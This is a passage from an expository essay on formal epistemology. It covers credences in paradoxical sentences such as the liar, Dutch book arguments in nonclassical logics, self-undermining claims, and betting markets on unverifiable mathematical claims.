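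Supervaluationists think that the conventions of language leave open several ways of assigning truth values, and they call a sentence true only if it is true on all of them. "L or not-L" passes this test even if neither L nor not-L does, so supervaluationists reject the argument by cases in step 7.

### Kripke's construction

To find out whether "What Ann said is true" is true, you find out what Ann said and whether things are that way. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) describes how Kripke made this procedure precise in his 1975 paper. At the start, no sentence counts as true or false. At each later stage, we classify the sentences that the ordinary facts and our earlier classifications settle. "A is true" gets A's existing classification, and "not A" gets the opposite. "A or B" counts as true once either part counts as true, and as false once both count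 as false. "A and B" counts as false once either part counts as false, and as true once both count as true.

Here is how five sentences fare:

| Sentence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Every later stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 + 2 = 4 | True | True | True | True |
| B: A is true | – | True | True | True |
| C: B is not true | – | – | False | False |
| D: A is true or L is true | – | True | True | True |
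| L: L is not true | – | – | – | – |

D counts as true even though it mentions L, because its other half is enough to make it true. Some sentences need infinitely many stages, such as the claim that everything in the series "A", "A is true", "'A is true' is true" and so on is true. But the process eventually reaches a stage after which no more sentences are added.

We can never classify L, because classifying it at any stage requires having classified it at an earlier one. Counting L as true at the start doesn't settle its value either, because it becomes false at the next stage, true again at the one after that, and so on forever.

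We could stop here and leave L without a status, or we could bring back classical logic and apply the word "true" only to the sentences that the procedure counted as true. Campbell-Moore points out that neither L nor not-L is then true. But L holds if it is not true, so step 6 fails.

She extends the procedure to probabilities, which gives some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The extension also lets her state a consistent rule of introspection. If it is true that a sentence's probability is at least 0.7, for example, then that claim about its probability is certain. The rule is consistent because it does not apply to unclassified claims, such as the claim that the probabilistic liar π has a probability of at least one half.

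### What credence to have in the liar

Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, represents the status of a sentence by the credence that someone who knew everything would have in it. She would have credence 1 in a true sentence and 0 in a false one. If L is neither true nor false, she would reject it and have credence 0. If L is both true and false, she would accept it and have credence 1. If L is half-true, her credence would be 1/2. Not-L has the same status as L on all three views, so she would have the same credence in both. Her credence in "A or B" would be the higher of her credences in A and B, and her credence in "A and B" would be the lower.

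| View | L | Not-L | L or not-L | L and not-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both true and false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Supervaluationist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Classical, without step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classical, without step 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top row corresponds to Field's view, though he would not say that L is neither true nor false, because anyone who asserts that L is not true has asserted L. Field treats the three statuses as a device for working out what follows from what, not as properties that sentences really have. An agent who agrees with him has no confidence in either L or not-L, and doesn't explain this in terms of truth.

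Tim Maudlin uses the same logic but denies that the third status gives any guidance about what to believe. On his view, a credence of 0 in L is no better than any other, and perhaps the agent should have no credence in L at all. This position is respectable but awkward for an agent who has to name a price for a bet on L.

The second row is Priest's view as Williams models it. In *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) question its credence of 1 in L, which records only the certainty that L is true. They suggest that if L is both true and false, it might be more natural to be certain that it is true and also certain that it is false.

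Philosophers also disagree about the supervaluationist row. Some think the view supports an imprecise credence, which is one way to suspend judgment. L is true on some of the open assignments and false on others, so the credence would range from 0 to 1.

### How the Dutch book argument works in other logics

In three of the six rows, the credences in L and not-L don't add up to 1. This would normally allow a Dutch book, but the usual argument relies on exactly one of the two tickets paying.

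The agent's prices for the two tickets form a point on a graph whose axes are the price of the ticket on L and the price of the ticket on not-L. In classical logic the tickets can pay (1, 0) or (0, 1), and coherent prices lie on the line segment between these points. The geometric proof in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) shows why. If the prices lie outside the region spanned by the possible payments, some combination of bets loses in every case. If they lie inside it, every combination either gains in some case or breaks even in all of them.

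That proof does not depend on what the possible payments are. If it is also possible that both tickets pay nothing, the point (0, 0) joins the other two and the segment becomes a triangle. Any prices that are not negative and add up to 1 or less are then safe, including 0.25 and 0.25. Jeff Paris's *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001) gives a general proof of this kind and applies it to several other logics, including intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "A or not A", and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

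Paris also found the axioms that the safe credences obey. His theorem applies if:

- every status corresponds to 0 or 1
- "A and B" is 1 exactly when both parts are 1
- "A or B" is 0 exactly when both parts are 0
- A implies B exactly when B's number can never be lower than A's.

An agent's credences are then safe if and only if they obey three rules. She must have credence 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every logical falsehood. She must be at least as confident in B as in A whenever A implies B. Her credences in "A or B" and "A and B" must add up to the same total as her credences in A and B. These rules are close to the ordinary axioms, except that "logical truth" and "implies" refer to the agent's own logic. The credences in the top two rows of the table obey all three rules.

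Williams also extended the accuracy argument to nonclassical truth values. In *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012), he argued that a rational agent's credences should be weighted averages of the possible truth-value assignments, whether or not those are classical.

The half-true view doesn't meet Paris's conditions, because it uses 1/2 as a truth value. Gil Sanchez and colleagues report axioms for it, one of which corrects a case of double counting. Normally, an agent's credence in x is the sum of her credences in "x and y" and "x and not y". But if x and y are both half-true, x and both conjunctions each have the value 1/2, so the sum is too large by 1/2. She therefore has to subtract her credence in "x and not x and y and not y", a sentence whose value is 1/2 in that case and 0 in all others.

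In their example, an agent has a credence of 1/3 in x, 1/4 in each of the conjunctions and 1/12 in the long conjunction. By the axiom, her credence in x should be 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/12 = 5/12. Suppose each ticket pays 12 times the value of its sentence. She sells the tickets on x and on the long conjunction for 4 and 1, and buys the other two for 3 each. The payouts she collects always equal the payouts she owes, so she loses 1 whatever happens.

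### What the tickets are worth

A bookmaker offers an agent one ticket that pays 1 if L is true and another that pays 1 if not-L is true. The bookmaker chooses whether the agent buys or sells. Everyone agrees that L has no ordinary truth value, so the tickets' worth depends on the payout their terms set for that case. The table gives the safe price for each ticket and the agent's loss on the pair if she trades at another price.

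| If L has no truth value, each ticket | Safe price of each | Loss at a price of 0 | Loss at 0.50 | Loss at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays nothing | 0 | None | 1 | 2 |
| pays half | 0.50 | 1 | None | 1 |
| pays in full | 1 | 2 | 1 | None |
| brings a refund | Any | None | None | None |

An agent who thinks L is half-true and buys the two tickets for 0.50 each loses 1 if they pay nothing. An agent who has credence 0 in both sentences and sells both tickets for nothing also loses 1 if each ticket pays 0.50. If the bets are refunded, nobody can win or lose.

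The prices change if a judge might rule that L is true or false. Suppose the agent gives each of those rulings a chance of 0.2 and gives "no truth value" a chance of 0.6. Each ticket is then worth 0.20 if valueless sentences pay nothing, and 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 if they pay half. If they bring a refund, only the other two rulings matter, and these are equally likely, so each ticket is again worth 0.50. With a refund, the agent's two prices still need to add up to 1. Otherwise the bookmaker can arrange bets so that the agent loses money if L is ruled true or false and breaks even if it is ruled to have no truth value.

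Williams notes that an agent can satisfy the accuracy argument and still be open to a Dutch book if her credence in a valueless sentence differs from what tickets on it pay. She can avoid this if the two numbers match, but he leaves open which should determine the other. A simpler solution is for someone who thinks L is half-true to keep that opinion and offer nothing for a ticket that pays nothing on half-truths. If she paid 0.50 for that ticket, she misjudged its value rather than the truth of L.

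This requires separating credence from fair price, and Gil Sanchez and colleagues think the argument needs that separation anyway. They question why an agent with a credence of 1/3 in x should sell a ticket for 4 if it pays 12 when x is true and 6 when x is half-true. A single credence isn't enough to price this ticket. If she has a credence of 1/3 that x is true and 0.3 that x is half-true, the ticket is worth 4 + 1.80 = 5.80 to her.

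They propose giving the agent a separate credence for each status. Her fair price for a ticket is then the average payment, weighted by those credences. They also propose a second kind of ticket, which pays only if the sentence has one named status and can expose faults that ordinary tickets miss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 that x is true and 0.25 that it is false, but only 0.50 that "x or not x" is true and 0.50 that it is half-true. Her average value for each sentence is 0.75, and no set of ordinary tickets guarantees her a loss. But she will pay 0.75 for a ticket that pays if x is true, and accept 0.50 for a ticket that pays if "x or not x" is true. The ticket she sold pays whenever the one she bought does, so she always loses at least 0.25.

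A classical logician who gives up step 6 is certain of L but also certain that L is not true, so she should pay nothing for a ticket that pays out "if L is true".

### An agent who is unsure which logic is right

Most people who look into the liar paradox don't end up certain of any of these views. In Williams's example, Ada rejects "L or not-L" completely, while Beth is certain of it because she considers it a logical truth. You find both persuasive, so your credence in "L or not-L" is 0.5. Both tell you that this is irrational. If rationality requires agents to follow the correct logic, the right credence is either 0 or 1. Since you are sure that one of them is right, you have to agree that your credence is irrational.

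If people disagreed about whether a friend was in the kitchen or the garden, their disagreement wouldn't be puzzling. They would agree that the most accurate credence that he is in the kitchen is either 0 or 1, but someone who doesn't know where he is can rationally settle on 0.5. Rationality is supposed to tell us how to handle this kind of uncertainty, and it can't if we are uncertain about what rationality requires.

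Williams concludes that rationality does not require anyone to follow the correct logic. As with unproved claims, an agent's credences need only be weighted averages over the cases she can't rule out, which here include both Ada's view and Beth's. Suppose you give each view a weight of 0.5 and have no idea which truth rule Beth should give up. Ada's view contributes 0 to every credence and Beth's contributes the rest, so you can rationally have a credence of 0.25 in L, 0.25 in not-L and 0.50 in "L or not-L".

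A more modest answer is that agents must respect only the logic they recognise as correct. Williams objects that this asks too little of someone like Sally, who is only 80% confident in modus ponens (the rule that C follows from A and "if A then C") because she has read about alleged counterexamples. She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but has a credence of only 0.5 in C. She doesn't recognise the rule as valid, so her credences are acceptable under the modest answer. But she is 80% confident that C follows from things she is certain of, so on Williams's account her credence in C must be at least 0.8.

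His solution has limits. An agent can average the views only if each gives the sentence a number, so she can't include Maudlin's. She may also break the rule without being able to tell, because the proof that a more accurate set of credences exists doesn't always provide a way to find it.

People might also disagree about Williams's own rule, which would create a revenge version of the problem. He considers two people who have no evidence about where their friend is. One has a credence of 0.5 that the friend is in the kitchen. The other follows a theory on which someone without evidence should have no confidence in either a claim or its negation. It seems reasonable to hedge between the two views. Williams replies that you can doubt his rule while obeying it, and that the two people may have the same attitude but describe it differently. He has not found a convincing revenge case, but doesn't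 rule one out. In *Belief Revision, Probabilism, and Logic Choice*, Mares (2014) also treats the choice of a logic as a problem for probability, and bases his theory on a paraconsistent logic.

### Two sentences that deny each other

The no–no paradox goes back to medieval logic, and Roy Sorensen gave it its modern name. It involves two sentences:

- N1: N2 is not true.
- N2: N1 is not true.

If both sentences were true, each one's claim about the other would be false. If neither were true, each one's claim about the other would be correct, and so both would be true. Exactly one must therefore be true. This is not a contradiction, but it is hard to see why one would be true and the other not, because they are alike in every relevant way.

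An agent who accepts this reasoning knows that exactly one of the two is true, so her credences in them must add up to 1. With no reason to favour either, she will probably choose 0.5 for each, as she would for the two sides of a coin. A Dutch book argument can't show that she must, since credences of 0.9 and 0.1 protect her from a guaranteed loss just as well.

Kripke's procedure treats N1 and N2 alike and classifies neither. Unlike L, though, they can be classified consistently. If we start by counting N1 as true and N2 as false, they keep those values at every later stage. The agent should have a credence of 0 in each if unclassified sentences are neither true nor false, 1 if they are both true and false, and 1/2 if they are half-true. Symmetry is therefore a reason to have the same credence in N1 and N2, but it doesn't determine what that credence should be.

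Two agents who both assign 0.5 to N1 and 0.5 to N2 may still disagree about "N1 and N2". An agent who thinks exactly one of the sentences is true has a credence of 0 in the conjunction, while one who thinks both are half-true has a credence of 0.5. If each agent buys a ticket on N1 and a ticket on N2 for 0.50 each, and the judge decides that neither sentence has a truth value, each agent loses 1 unless the terms provide for half payment or a refund.

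Some philosophers think symmetry also requires two sentences so alike to have the same truth value. This conflicts with classical logic and the two truth rules, which together imply that N1 and N2 differ. Sorensen accepts that they differ and concludes that a sentence can be true without anything making it true. His critics reply that the same logic and rules can be used to "prove" that the moon is made of cheese, from the sentence "If this sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese." They don't think the lack of a contradiction in the case of N1 and N2 is enough reason to trust the logic and rules there.

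An agent who can't decide between Sorensen and a critic who agrees with Field can use Williams's method. If she gives each view a weight of 0.5, her credence is 0.25 in N1, 0.25 in N2 and 0.5 in "N1 or N2". She should then pay the same price for a ticket on N1 as for a ticket on N2, and that price is 0.25 if tickets on valueless sentences pay nothing.

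## How to avoid losing money on paradoxical bets

Suppose π is true exactly when an agent's credence in π is below one half. She uses her credence as the price at which she will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if π is true. A bookmaker sees the price and decides whether she buys or sells. If her credence is 0.6, π is false, so the bookmaker sells her the ticket for 0.60 and it pays nothing. If her credence is 0.3, π is true, so he buys the ticket from her for 0.30 and she has to pay him 1.

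| Her credence and price | Is π true? | What the bookmaker does | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Buys from her | 1 |
| 0.3 | Yes | Buys from her | 0.70 |
| 0.49 | Yes | Buys from her | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | No | Sells to her | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | No | Sells to her | 0.60 |
| 1 | No | Sells to her | 1 |

Here the bookmaker needs only one ticket, even if the agent's other credences are coherent, whereas the Dutch book on rain required two tickets and incoherent prices. The bookmaker has to know only the agent's price and the wording of π.

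### Why every credence loses

Caie showed that this happens for π and its negation, and Campbell-Moore extended the result to every undermining claim whose truth depends only on the agent's credences. Whatever those credences are, the bookmaker can find a single ticket that is certain to lose the agent money.

The bookmaker makes the agent buy a ticket if it costs more than it will pay, and sell it if it costs less, so she loses the difference. She avoids a loss only if every ticket's price equals its payout, which is either 0 or 1. She would therefore have to be correctly certain that the undermining claim is true, or correctly certain that it is false, but the definition of an undermining claim rules out both.

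Self-fulfilling claims are less dangerous. Suppose a claim is true exactly when Alice's credence in it is at least one half. If her credence is 1, she pays 1 for a ticket that pays 1, and if it is 0, the ticket is free and worthless. Both credences are stable, and she loses money only at credences between them. At 0.7, for example, the claim is true, so she loses 0.30 if she sells the ticket for 0.70. Alice also breaks even on average with her flexible boss if she bets at her stable credence of about 0.556, because the ticket's price then equals its average payout.

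### Whether the loss shows irrationality

If every credence in π leads to a loss, we can't use the loss to tell rational credences from irrational ones. It seems too harsh to call everyone who has a credence in π irrational, since a person can have one just by reading the sentence and forming an opinion.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt, meaning an agent's suspicion that her own beliefs are incoherent. To tell them apart, we hold the bets fixed and ask how they would turn out if the agent had believed something else. If a winning ticket pays 1, an agent who buys a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain for 0.60 each loses 0.20 whatever the weather and whatever anyone believes, so her bets reveal incoherence. Bets that reveal only self-doubt lose only in situations where the agent's beliefs would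 lead her to make them.

Briggs borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. An agent who knows she is about to take the drug will sell a ticket today for 0.01 that pays 1 if she can fly. Tomorrow she will buy it back for 0.99, so she is certain to lose 0.98. Without the drug, she would not buy the ticket back and would keep her 0.01. Nothing is wrong with her opinion today, and it would be much worse for her to become confident now that she can fly because a drug is about to convince her of it.

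The test gives a similar answer for π. An agent with a credence of 0.6 buys the ticket for 0.60 and loses. But if she held the same ticket and her credence were 0.3, π would be true and she would gain 0.40. The bet therefore does not show that she is incoherent, although she is if she knows her credence exactly. If she is coherent, she loses because she is mistaken about which side of one half her credence is on.

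The test is harder to apply to an algorithm. If a fixed computation determines its credence in π, that credence could not have been different, so the ticket loses in every possible situation. To avoid calling the algorithm incoherent, one would have to consider mathematically impossible situations, as Hacking does for an agent who hasn't yet worked out a digit of the number π. Mahtani's *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency* offers a test that may avoid this difficulty, on which an agent is incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims. The two rain tickets lose whatever "rain" means. The ticket on π would pay if "credence" referred to somebody else's lower credence, so by this test neither the person nor the algorithm seems incoherent.

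### Choosing the smallest loss

Some credences in π still cost less than others. An agent with a credence of 0 loses 1, while an agent with a credence of 0.5 loses 0.5. Caie proposed that if an agent cannot help regarding some losing bets as fair, she should choose the credences that minimise her possible loss. For the ticket on π, that credence is 0.5. It makes π false, so a ticket on not-π pays 1, and she loses nothing on that ticket if she prices it at 1. Caie's argument from accuracy also led to credences of 0.5 in π and 1 in not-π.

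The rule has to specify which bets it covers. If her prices are 0.50 and 1, the bookmaker can sell her both tickets for 1.50. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 0.50. She could avoid a loss on the pair by making her prices add to 1, but she would then lose more than necessary on at least one ticket. Campbell-Moore proves that this conflict arises for any undermining claim whose truth depends only on the agent's credences in it and its negation.

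She therefore considers only single tickets that pay 1. Even then, reducing the loss on one ticket can increase the loss on another. Her example is δ′, a variant of the earlier sentence δ with 0.55 in place of 0.6. It is true if the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.55 and her credence in not-δ′ is at least 0.2. Compare two pairs of credences, both of which make δ′ true:

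| Credence in δ′ | Credence in not-δ′ | Loss on δ′ ticket | Loss on not-δ′ ticket | Average loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.45 |

Of all pairs, the top row has the lowest average loss and the bottom row has the lowest maximum loss, so an agent should choose based on which of the two it wants to minimize.

Campbell-Moore prefers minimising the average loss, because minimising the maximum can leave an agent with losses she could easily avoid. Suppose an agent prices π at 0.50 and can lose 0.50 on that ticket. If she prices not-π at 1, she loses nothing on it, but if she prices it at 0.50, she loses another 0.50. The maximum rule permits both prices because her largest loss on either ticket is 0.50 in both cases.

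But the average loss on these tickets equals the mean absolute error of the agent's credences. Minimising it therefore has the same kind of strange consequences as minimising inaccuracy, such as sometimes requiring negative credences. Campbell-Moore rejects both rules and questions their shared assumption that the agent should bet at her credences.

### Betting at a price that is not your credence

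Suppose the agent knows that her credence in π is 0. She can work out that π is true, so she should be willing to pay up to 1 for the ticket. If she knows that her credence is 0.6, she can work out that π is false, so her fair price is 0. In both cases, her fair price equals the ticket's payout. She can trade at these prices without losing money because the truth of π depends on her credence, not on the price at which she trades.

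Campbell-Moore tentatively extends the idea to "the coin lands heads or π is true". If the agent's credence in π is below one half, π is true and a ticket on the whole statement is worth 1. Otherwise, π is false and the ticket is worth the agent's credence in heads. Campbell-Moore leaves a general rule for such combined statements to future work.

If the agent adopted her fair price as her new credence, each change would alter the truth value of π, and with it the fair price, so she would keep switching between 0 and 1. Campbell-Moore suggests that she should perhaps keep her current credence and bet using a different number.

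Anyone who defines credence as a betting price cannot accept this advice. But there are other reasons to separate credence from betting price. A bookmaker may know more than the agent does, or his offer may itself be evidence about whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would leave him without the fare.

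Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, responds to a more general objection, that an agent should pay whatever price maximises her expected utility, which often differs from her credence. For example, take an agent with Caie's credences of 0.5 in π and 1 in not-π. If she buys a ticket on π for p, her expected gain is

0.5 × (1 − p) − 1 × p

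This is zero when p is 1/3, so that is her fair price. Her fair price for a ticket on not-π is 2/3. These prices add up to 1 even though her credences add up to 1.5, so the bookmaker can't profit by selling her both tickets. He can still sell her the ticket on π for 1/3, and it will pay nothing. To avoid that loss, she has to use her knowledge that her credence makes π false.

A person who stays coherent by being unsure whether her credence in π is above or below one half can still lose money. She can't work out whether π is true, so she will probably value the ticket at about 0.50. A bookmaker who could measure her credence more accurately than she can would take about 0.50 from her on every bet. Her best defence is to bet only after finding out what her credence was when π referred to it.

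### When the claim is about the price

Campbell-Moore raises a harder case in a footnote but does not resolve it. The sentence ρ is true if and only if the agent's fair price for a ticket on ρ is below one half. If her fair price is 0.30, ρ is true and the ticket pays 1, so the price is too low. At 0.60, ρ is false and the ticket pays nothing, so the price is too high. Separating price from credence does not help, because ρ is about the price. An agent who knows her price and its effect on ρ cannot have a single fair price.

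A real contract would have to refer to a price that someone can check, such as the one the agent posts, so we take ρ to refer to that price. The obvious defence is to refuse the bet. She loses nothing by refusing if she has no other reason to care about ρ, although she should check how the contract settles if she posts no price. But she can't always refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses forced betting, in which an agent must post prices and an opponent chooses the size and direction of the bets. A dealer who has promised to quote a price on every contract is in a similar position.

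She could also post one price for buying and a higher one for selling. Dealers in ordinary bets have reason to do this too, because a seller receives money now and pays out later, while a buyer has to wait. Whether it protects her from ρ depends on which price the contract uses:

- If ρ is true when her buying price is below one half, she can buy at 0.49 and sell at 1. This makes ρ true, so she gains 0.51 if she buys and breaks even if she sells.
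- If ρ is true when her selling price is below one half, she can buy at 0 and sell at 0.50. This makes ρ false, so she breaks even if she buys and gains 0.50 if she sells.
- If ρ is true when the midpoint of the two prices is below one half, her only safe prices are 0 for buying and 1 for selling, which amounts to refusing the bet.

A narrow gap between her buying and selling prices helps little when the contract refers to their midpoint. If she buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51, the midpoint is 0.50 and ρ is false. The bookmaker sells her a worthless ticket for 0.49, only 0.01 less than she would have paid at the midpoint. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) studies a similar method for forecasters, who may choose two nearby numbers instead of drawing one at random. These forecasters aim for an accurate long-run record, which is a different problem from avoiding losses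 to a bookmaker who can choose the direction of each bet.

Fixing the price in advance doesn't help the agent if the bookmaker sees it before he chooses whether to buy or sell. She could seal it in an envelope, but if she always writes 0.50, he will learn to sell her the ticket, which is worthless at that price. If he has to choose first and she can then pick any price, she has the advantage, and no sensible bookmaker would accept those terms. When he has agreed to sell, she names 0.49 and gains 0.51. When he has agreed to buy, she names 0.50 and sells him a worthless ticket.

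### Drawing the price at random

A fairer arrangement is for the bookmaker to commit to buying or selling before the agent tosses a coin to set the price at 0.49 or 0.51. Suppose he has committed to selling. If the price is 0.49, ρ is true and she gains 0.51. If it is 0.51, ρ is false and she loses 0.51. Her expected gain is

½ × 0.51 − ½ × 0.51 = 0

If he has committed to buying, her gains and losses change places and the expected gain is still zero.

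| What the bookmaker knows when he chooses | How she sets the price | Her average gain per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The price | Always 0.50 | −0.50 |
| The price | Coin toss between 0.49 and 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Only that she will toss a coin | Coin toss between 0.49 and 0.51 | 0 |

The coin has to be fair. If 0.49 came up 60% of the time, the bookmaker could commit to buying every time, and the agent would lose about 0.10 per ticket on average. Even with a fair coin, the agent wins or loses 0.51 on each ticket, and after 100 tickets would typically be up or down by about 5. The method removes the bookmaker's advantage but not the risk, so an agent who can refuse the bet usually should.

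Forecasters have a related problem. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine that it rains if and only if the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster who announces one definite number each day cannot be calibrated, because it always rains after a forecast of 40% and never after one of 60%. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who draws her number at random can be calibrated whatever the weather, even if it depends on the probabilities she uses for the draw, as long as it does not depend on the number she draws. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) notes that the numbers she draws from can be arbitrarily close together.

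That guarantee does not cover ρ, which depends on the price the agent actually draws. Tickets priced at 0.49 always pay out and tickets priced at 0.51 never do, so her prices are badly calibrated. She breaks even only because the bookmaker cannot react to the draw.

Foster and Hart prefer a smoother measure of calibration that groups nearby forecasts. Her record looks good by this measure because half of the tickets pay and their average price is 0.50. They show that a forecaster can do well on the smoother measure without randomising, even if everyone sees the forecast before acting. That is enough for a traveller deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who has no reason to treat 49% and 51% very differently. But it does not protect the agent from a bookmaker who buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51. He would lose his advantage only if, like Alice's boss, he could not measure such small differences.

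### Claims that no finite check can settle

Anyone who can look up the agent's credence or price can settle a bet on π or ρ, even though the agent influences the answer. For many unproved claims, the agent has no influence on the answer, but people may never be able to tell which side of the bet has won.

One solution is to bet on whether someone will prove the claim by a certain date, rather than on whether it is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that real prediction markets on such questions often amount to this. The two bets can have very different values, as the Gödel sentence G of F shows. If an agent is 99% confident that F is consistent, a ticket that pays $1 if G is true is worth $0.99 to her. A ticket that pays $1 if someone proves G in F by 2030 is worth at most $0.01, because F proves G only if F is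 inconsistent, in which case G is false.

Bets on some claims do not need a deadline. "Bob will die" is verifiable, meaning that if it is true, we will eventually find out, so a ticket on it can pay when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, meaning that if it is false, we will eventually find out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that a ticket on this claim should pay $1 immediately, and that the holder must return the dollar if Bob dies.

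The same contract works for G and for the claim that there are no more Fermat primes. For G, the seller pays 1 now and gets it back if anyone finds a proof of G in F. So agents can bet on G even though F cannot prove it. The practical difficulties are ordinary ones, such as whether the holder can still return the money in fifty years.

The twin prime conjecture is harder. If it is true, then for every number N there is a pair of primes above N that differ by two. Searching for pairs can neither verify nor refute it, because any pair we find might be the last, and if we fail to find another, it might be further on.

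Settling such claims by checking only the numbers up to some limit, and raising the limit each day, can give the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of the claim that some number is at least as large as every number. This is false, but it holds among the numbers up to 100, because 100 is at least as large as all of them, and it holds for every other limit for the same reason. The ticket would therefore be worth 1 every day.

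No other simple payout can work in general. A claim such as "for every x there is a y such that ..." has two layers, and claims can have any number of them. Once a market includes claims with four layers, no computable rule can set daily ticket values that approach 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. This is because "the value of this ticket approaches 1" is itself a claim with only three layers. If the rule worked, three layers would be enough to express the truth of every claim, which contradicts Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

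### Turning the claim into a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead adapt a game from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The ticket holder plays the Verifier, and an opponent plays the Falsifier. If the claim begins "there is an x", the Verifier chooses a finite list of numbers, and the claim becomes that at least one of them satisfies the rest of the statement. If it begins "for every x", the Falsifier chooses the list, and the claim becomes that all of them do. They continue until only a finite calculation is left, which decides who wins the $1.

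In financial terms, a ticket on "there is an x" is an option, because the holder may exchange it for a ticket on any finite list she chooses. The holder of a ticket on "for every x" must accept an exchange for a ticket on whichever finite list her opponent chooses.

Suppose the ticket is on the twin prime conjecture and the Falsifier chooses N = 1,000. The Verifier answers with 1,019 and wins, because a quick calculation confirms that 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. The game also gives the right result for the false claim that some number is at least as large as every number. The Verifier has to choose her list first, so the Falsifier wins by naming a number larger than any on it.

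Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh imagine a market in which the traders are computer programs that can each spend only their own money. At equilibrium prices, no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The price of every claim approaches a limit, which is 1 if some program playing the Verifier can beat every program playing the Falsifier, and 0 if some program can always win as the Falsifier.

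This is enough for the twin prime conjecture. If it is true, the Verifier can win by searching upwards from N until she finds a pair of twin primes. If it is false, the Falsifier can win by choosing an N above the last pair, and some program does so even if nobody knows which one. The price would therefore approach the right answer, although nobody could say how quickly.

With a third layer, the price can go wrong even for an obvious truth. Consider the claim that for every sentence x there is a number y such that, if F proves x at all, it has a proof with a code number below y. This is true because y can be any number above the proof's code if there is a proof, and any number at all if there isn't. But no program can always find a suitable y, because it could then tell which sentences F proves by checking every proof up to y, which no program can do. So the Verifier has no computable way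 to win against every opponent. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's theorem therefore does not determine the limit of the price, and an agent could be certain of the claim but have good reason not to pay 1 for the ticket.

In practice, the price would also depend on how much it costs to play. If the Falsifier chose an N with a million digits, the Verifier might run out of computer time before she found a pair. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that traders could pay separately for the programs that play the game, so that market prices can reflect this cost. A real contract would also need a deadline for each move, which would make the ticket partly a bet on computing power.

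### Markets that pay according to their own forecasts

Some questions can't be settled by any finite calculation, such as what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose paying forecasters according to later forecasts. People report their probabilities one at a time, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much better their report matched the final one than the previous report did.

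The final forecaster has seen the most information, so the market treats her report as the true answer. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that no forecaster gains by lying if the others report honestly. The proof assumes that the forecasters are perfectly rational, share the same initial probabilities, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. The market must also exclude enough of the last forecasters from the main payment. Without these conditions, a forecaster might gain by misleading later ones.

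At least one real market has paid out according to its own prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers settled the bets at the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly. But the traders had expected an ordinary market, so we can infer little about how they would behave if they knew that only the final price mattered. The paper describes a market that settles at its own final price as a bubble, because its tickets have no value apart from what people will pay for them.

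A ticket that pays its own final price is self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the price to end at 0.80, the ticket is worth 0.80, and the same is true of any other price. An undermining version would pay 1 if its own final price were below 0.50 and nothing otherwise. If the price were 0.40 just before closing, traders would rush to buy a ticket that was about to pay 1, and if it were 0.60, they would rush to sell. The price would probably hover around 0.50, and the last trader could decide the outcome. Closing the market at a random moment would make it harder to plan to be that trader, just as tossing a coin to set the price after the bookmaker has committed takes away his advantage.

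## How to act without a proof

An agent often has to act on a claim before anyone has proved it. Suppose an action gains 10 if a claim is true and loses 100 if it is false, and doing nothing costs nothing. Suppose also that acting does not affect whether the claim is true. If the agent's credence in the claim is c, acting has an expected value of

10c − 100(1 − c) = 110c − 100

The expected value of acting is positive when her credence c is above 100/110, or about 0.91. At a credence of 0.95, it is 4.5, so she should act without a proof. The threshold is always the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain. If she could lose only 10, the threshold would be 0.5, and if she could lose 10,000, it would be 0.999.

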